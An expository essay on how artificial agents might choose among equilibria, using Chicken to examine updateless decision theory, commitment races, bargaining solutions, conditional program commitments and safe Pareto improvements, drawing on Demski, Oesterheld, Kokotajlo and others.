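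Classical game theory has no agreed method for choosing among equilibria. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure that picks one equilibrium in every game, but it never became standard. The procedure treats players in identical positions alike, so in Chicken it picks the mixed equilibrium, where the drivers sometimes crash. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld says that few people work on the problem because it seems intractable. Someone who only wants to predict human behaviour doesn't have to solve it, because humans make the choice themselves, often by convention. For example, two Americans walking towards each other may each step to the right because they drive on the right, though Filan, the interviewer, finds that this fails surprisingly often. But someone who builds an agent must give it some way of choosing, and agents that have never met may share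 no conventions.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that two ways updateless decision theory (UDT) once seemed likely to help players cooperate don't work without further conceptual advances, which he suspects won't look much like UDT. The first is that a UDT agent chooses a whole policy, so it can choose one that gives others a reason to cooperate. The second is that it may treat its own cooperation as evidence that other UDT agents will cooperate.

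### Committing first

Suppose Row is updateless, while Column learns Row's policy and responds to it. If Row's policy is to go straight whatever happens, Column swerves, so Row gets 7 and Column gets 2. If Row's policy is to swerve, Column goes straight and the payoffs are reversed. Row therefore goes straight. An updateless player can also adopt a policy of never giving in to bullies, and a bully who knows this gains nothing by making a threat.

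Now suppose both players are updateless. Each chooses a policy without seeing the other's, and if both choose to go straight whatever happens, both get 0. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper at the same time. Followers of other theories also have to choose simultaneously, but unlike updateless agents, they can use past experience to guess what the other player will do.

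Whether such an agent commits depends on its prior. Suppose Row thinks that Column will wait and adapt with probability c, and will otherwise have committed to going straight. Committing is then worth 7c to Row. Waiting is worth 2 if Column has committed. If Column is waiting too, suppose they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 4.67. Committing is better when

7c > 4.67c + 2(1 − c),

which is true if c is above about 0.46. Two players who each give the other an even chance of adapting will both commit, and they will certainly crash. Each has maximised expected utility by its own prior.

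| Row | Column | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | Adapts to Row's policy | 7, 2 |
| Updateless and committed to going straight | The same, but unrelated to Row | 0, 0 |
| Updateless | An exact copy, as both players know | 6, 6 |

UDT does well against a known copy because both will have the same policy, and swerving is the best policy for both to have. It has trouble with players who are not copies.

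Defenders of UDT can point out that an updateless agent can respond to anything it later learns, if a policy of doing so looks best in advance. But the agent has to decide in advance which observations to respond to. Responding to Column's commitment gives Column a reason to commit, while ignoring it risks a crash.

### Earlier and later in logical time

Demski describes an updateless agent as deciding "before" other agents in *logical time*, which orders events by what depends on what rather than by the clock. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) explains the idea informally with a chess example. A player considers moving a bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that it ends in defeat and moves another piece. The real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game is earlier in logical time, even though nobody played it.

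A player who predicts another player becomes later than that player in logical time, so two players who try to predict each other are competing to be later. In Chicken, however, the earlier player has the advantage, because the later player adapts. Nash equilibrium assumes a loop in which each player is later than the other, and Demski leaves open whether such loops make sense.

More computing power can thus be a disadvantage. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can simulate the predictor. It does so, learns what is in the opaque box, and takes both boxes. The predictor has much less computing power but can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent had settled on taking only the opaque box before running the simulation, it would have found $1 million inside.

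Demski thinks this problem connects games with *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about things an agent could in principle work out. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so an updateless agent of limited size has to decide how much to think before it chooses a policy. A later version, UDT 2, makes this decision as it goes along and represents policies as programs. Its early beliefs must at least be good enough for it to judge how poor they are. But logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of such beliefs, guarantees essentially nothing about their quality early on.

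When two agents of this kind meet, each does best if it understands how the other will respond and still commits first. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent must choose a complete policy, which is harder than choosing a single act, and the race leaves it less time to do so.

### One game becomes many

Players might instead learn which equilibrium to expect. Most of the accounts Demski knows, such as fictitious play, rely on repetition, whether the players really repeat the game or only imagine doing so. Players who learn this way often end up in a correlated equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma still means mutual defection.

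But a player who knows that the other is learning can take advantage of this. Suppose Column uses fictitious play, and its record shows ten earlier rounds of Chicken, in all of which Row swerved. Column goes straight as long as Row has swerved more than two-thirds of the time. If Row now goes straight in every round, they crash five or six times, after which Column swerves and Row gets 7 a round. Over a hundred rounds, Row earns at least 658. If Row had responded to Column's moves by swerving, it would have earned 200. If the hundred rounds are imaginary, the crashes do no harm.

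Row is then playing a repeated game, although the aim was to learn how to play a single one. Yoav Shoham and colleagues raised this problem in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, a paper Demski relies on, and noted that learning is difficult to separate from teaching. A commenter on Demski's 2018 essay suggested letting players learn without remembering individual rounds. Demski replied that a learning method could still check whether going straight causes the other player to learn to swerve.

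Repetition makes cooperation possible, but by the folk theorem it also adds many equilibria, some of them very bad. Demski says repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the players can do well by cooperating but may settle on a worse equilibrium.

He finds the same pattern in FairBot, which seems at first to involve no learning. If we treat its search for a proof as a series of rounds, we can read "P is provable" as "P has been true in every round so far". In the first round there is no history, so every statement counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, and then it always defects, a strategy game theorists call *grim trigger*. FairBot's actual move is the one these imaginary rounds settle on, which is cooperation with another FairBot and defection against an unconditional defector.

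This reading also explains why two programs end up defecting if each defects when it can prove the other defects and cooperates otherwise. They defect in the first round and never stop, so their first move determines which equilibrium they reach. Demski says the analogy is far from a proof, but he takes it as a sign that even agents based on logic coordinate by a simple kind of learning.

### Priors that do not match

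Several instances of one UDT agent can coordinate because they all use the same prior. Demski compares this to moral theories in which people choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Such theories assume that everyone reasons from the same state of ignorance, but separate agents that set aside everything they have learned have no reason to expect their priors to match.

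Demski still thinks updatelessness is wise with respect to observations of the world, but not with respect to the results of thinking, and he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. One option he considers is an agent that learns which updateless policies are worth having. If agents built their veils carefully from what they had learned, the veils would be more likely to match.

Demski returned to the question in 2024 with *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which starts from the counterfactual mugging problem. Suppose Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. In his version, Omega comes back a week later with the same request about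 the same toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so it pays again.

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered. This could help two agents notice that their priors differ. But each agent still has to decide which discoveries should change its policy, and agents with different starting points can decide differently.

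### A version of UDT based on proofs

Under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant denies that others can exploit an agent for thinking more, and defines a version of UDT to support this. The agent chooses the action a for which it can prove the highest guarantee u:

UDT = argmaxₐ maxᵤ □(UDT = a → utility ≥ u).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2, because both players run the same program, so it gets at least 2. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 2, while going straight guarantees only 0 unless the agent can prove that its opponent will then swerve. It therefore swerves against itself and against a "madman" who always goes straight.

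The agent cannot prove in advance that it will swerve. If it could, it could also prove "if I go straight, I get 7", because the "if" part would be false, and it would then go straight. The same problem arises for an agent choosing between five and ten dollars.

Another commenter asks what a human should do in Chicken against this agent if it has far more computing power and can simulate the human. The commenter would go straight. The agent would discover this and swerve, so the human would get 7 and the agent, despite being more powerful, would get 2.

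The first participant accepts this, but attributes the human's advantage solely to trusting that the agent's axioms are consistent, and so that the agent will not falsely prove that the human swerves. The agent can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so in this respect the human predicts the agent better than the agent predicts itself. The participant then asks for a strategy that beats the agent without this assumption, swerves against itself and does not inspect how the agent would treat other opponents, but nobody in the discussion offers one.

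The exchange does not solve Demski's problem. The agent treats whatever it proves about its opponent as fixed, so the human can make it swerve by going straight. A *logically updateless* agent would not treat these proofs as fixed. It might go straight even after proving that the human will, which would remove the human's incentive to go straight. But nobody knows how to build such an agent in general, and two of them could crash, as the committed drivers did.

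### Commitment races

Chicken is one case of a wider problem that Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose acts only for their expected consequences and do not care how the current incentives came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, although the group would do better if they all learned more first.

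Even commitments that look reasonable can lead to conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above what the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

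Both solutions are formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement. Let d be a player's payoff if there is no agreement, and b the most that player could get from one without leaving the other worse off than with none. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement at which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

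(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂).

Suppose both players get 0 if they don't agree. If they do, Row can get any amount r up to 10, and Column gets 10 − r/2.

| Solution | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If Row has committed to accepting no less than 10 and Column no less than 6.67, they cannot agree, and each would regard the other as the aggressor.

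One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit while they still know little. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software can bind itself more firmly and credibly than people can, by changing its own code. He thinks the problem might be serious but isn't certain.

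A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally proposed that an agent should refuse to simulate others until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is only that the proposed solution can prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly. Refusing to simulate others protects an agent from pressure but does not make its demands compatible with anyone else's.

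### Agreeing on a bargaining solution

If all agents used the same bargaining solution, they would avoid the war in Kokotajlo's example. In an older online discussion, one contributor claimed that we know how to build agents that share gains fairly and punish defectors in only two kinds of game. In symmetric games, the players can choose the best correlated equilibrium that treats them alike, which gives each driver in Chicken 5.25. In games with *transferable utility*, where players can pay each other in something they value equally, they can use the *Shapley value*. It gives each player the average amount they add to the group's total, taken over every order in which the players could join. Suppose Row can earn 2 alone, Column can earn 1 alone and together they can earn 9. Row adds 2 by joining first or 8 by joining second, so Row gets 5. Column adds 1 or 7, so Column gets 4.

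The contributor doubted that any single-player decision theory could solve the other cases. Another participant pointed out that in 1953 Nash had extended his solution to all two-player games, and the contributor conceded the point. Several rival proposals exist for larger groups. So agents lack a reason to expect the same solution from each other.

The players would also have to agree on what happens if talks fail. In Chicken, both formulas give each driver 6 if the alternative is a crash. But if Row can convince Column that the alternative is the equilibrium in which Row goes straight, Row would get 7 without a deal and has no reason to accept 6. In Nash's 1953 theory, the players choose threats that determine what happens if talks fail. The theory assumes that they can bind themselves to these threats, so anyone who can commit to a threat early still has an advantage.

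### Commitments that depend on each other

A program can commit conditionally, for example by cooperating only if its opponent has committed to do the same. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this approach to players with private information.

Suppose Row and Column dispute a prize worth 10, and a fight would cost each of them 2. Only Column knows whether it is strong, in which case it would win 80% of the time, or weak, in which case it would win 20%. A strong Column expects 6 from fighting and a weak one expects 0. Row can avoid a fight by offering 6 and keeping 4. If Row offers nothing, a weak Column has no reason to fight and Row keeps all 10, but a strong Column fights and Row averages 0. If Row thinks both types equally likely, it expects 5 from offering nothing, so it makes no offer, and they fight half the time.

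If Column could prove its strength, the players would not need to fight. But the proof might reveal plans that Row could use against Column. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider programs that can disclose such information on condition that the other player's program will not exploit it. They prove a folk theorem for these programs and give conditions under which the players can reach efficient agreements.

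This requires programs that can read each other and information that others can verify. It also leaves the choice among equilibria open, because a folk theorem shows that many agreements are possible. Timing remains a problem. If two agents each lock their successor into demanding 60% of something before either can check the other's commitment, they will discover too late that their demands add up to 120%.

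### Making conflict less costly

Another approach accepts that players may fail to agree. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how players bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022. It grew out of *surrogate goals*, which, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named a year later. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something harmless, so that a blackmailer will threaten that instead of something that matters, and carrying out the threat will do less damage.

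Chicken shows why the method must leave bargaining unchanged. Suppose each car's owner hands the driving to a robot, and soft bumpers raise the payoff of a crash from 0 to 1. If the robots drive exactly as before, neither owner can lose. In the mixed equilibrium, they crash one time in nine, so each owner's average payoff rises from 4.67 to 4.78. But if the robots adjust to the bumpers, each swerves only half the time in the new mixed equilibrium. They crash one time in four, and each owner's average payoff falls to 4.

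The owners therefore need to commit their robots to driving as if crashes were still worth 0, but each owner has a reason to cheat. If Column's robot still swerves two times in three, Row's can earn 5 by always going straight, because a crash is now worth more than 0.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers the approach unusually robust because it can reduce the cost of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, Row demands 10 and Column demands 6.67. Row would get 6.67 by giving in completely, and Column would get 5 by doing the same. Programs that renegotiate after their first demands clash could, under suitable conditions, guarantee each player at least that much. Row and Column would then avoid the war while still disagreeing about fairness.

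The agenda also notes that agents might not adopt such improvements, because they or their developers may first lock in incompatible commitments or weaken the other parties' reasons to take part. A player may also refuse to join if it suspects that less harmful conflict will encourage others to demand more. Finding an improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify afterwards. They give efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some cases and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

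Even a successful improvement does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. The bumpers make a crash less harmful, but they do not determine which driver gets 7 when there is no crash.

### Whether naturalistic theories choose better

In symmetric games between known copies, evidential, functional and updateless players choose better than causal ones. In Chicken, they can get 6 each, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. The advantage comes from how they evaluate acts, since causal agents inside the same world do not share it. It disappears when the players' positions or interests differ, because "do what is best if we both do it" no longer identifies one outcome.

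In other games, naturalistic agents have no general advantage. Reflective oracles can lead them to any of the three equilibria in Chicken, and two pairs of learning agents that differ only in their priors can reach different outcomes. An updateless agent does better than an adaptive one against players who adapt, but worse against an opponent that has made the same commitment. Commitment can help or hurt non-naturalistic agents too. A causal agent that can throw away its steering wheel has the same reason to do so, and two such agents can also crash.

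Players modelled as part of the world can use facts that the payoff table leaves out, such as a shared history, readable code or the side of the road people drive on. These facts can help players coordinate if each expects the others to use them in the same way. They can also make coordination harder because, as Oesterheld says on AXRP, more ways to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria to choose from. He adds that an agent can be extremely good at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium, since in any Nash equilibrium every player is already responding as well as it can.
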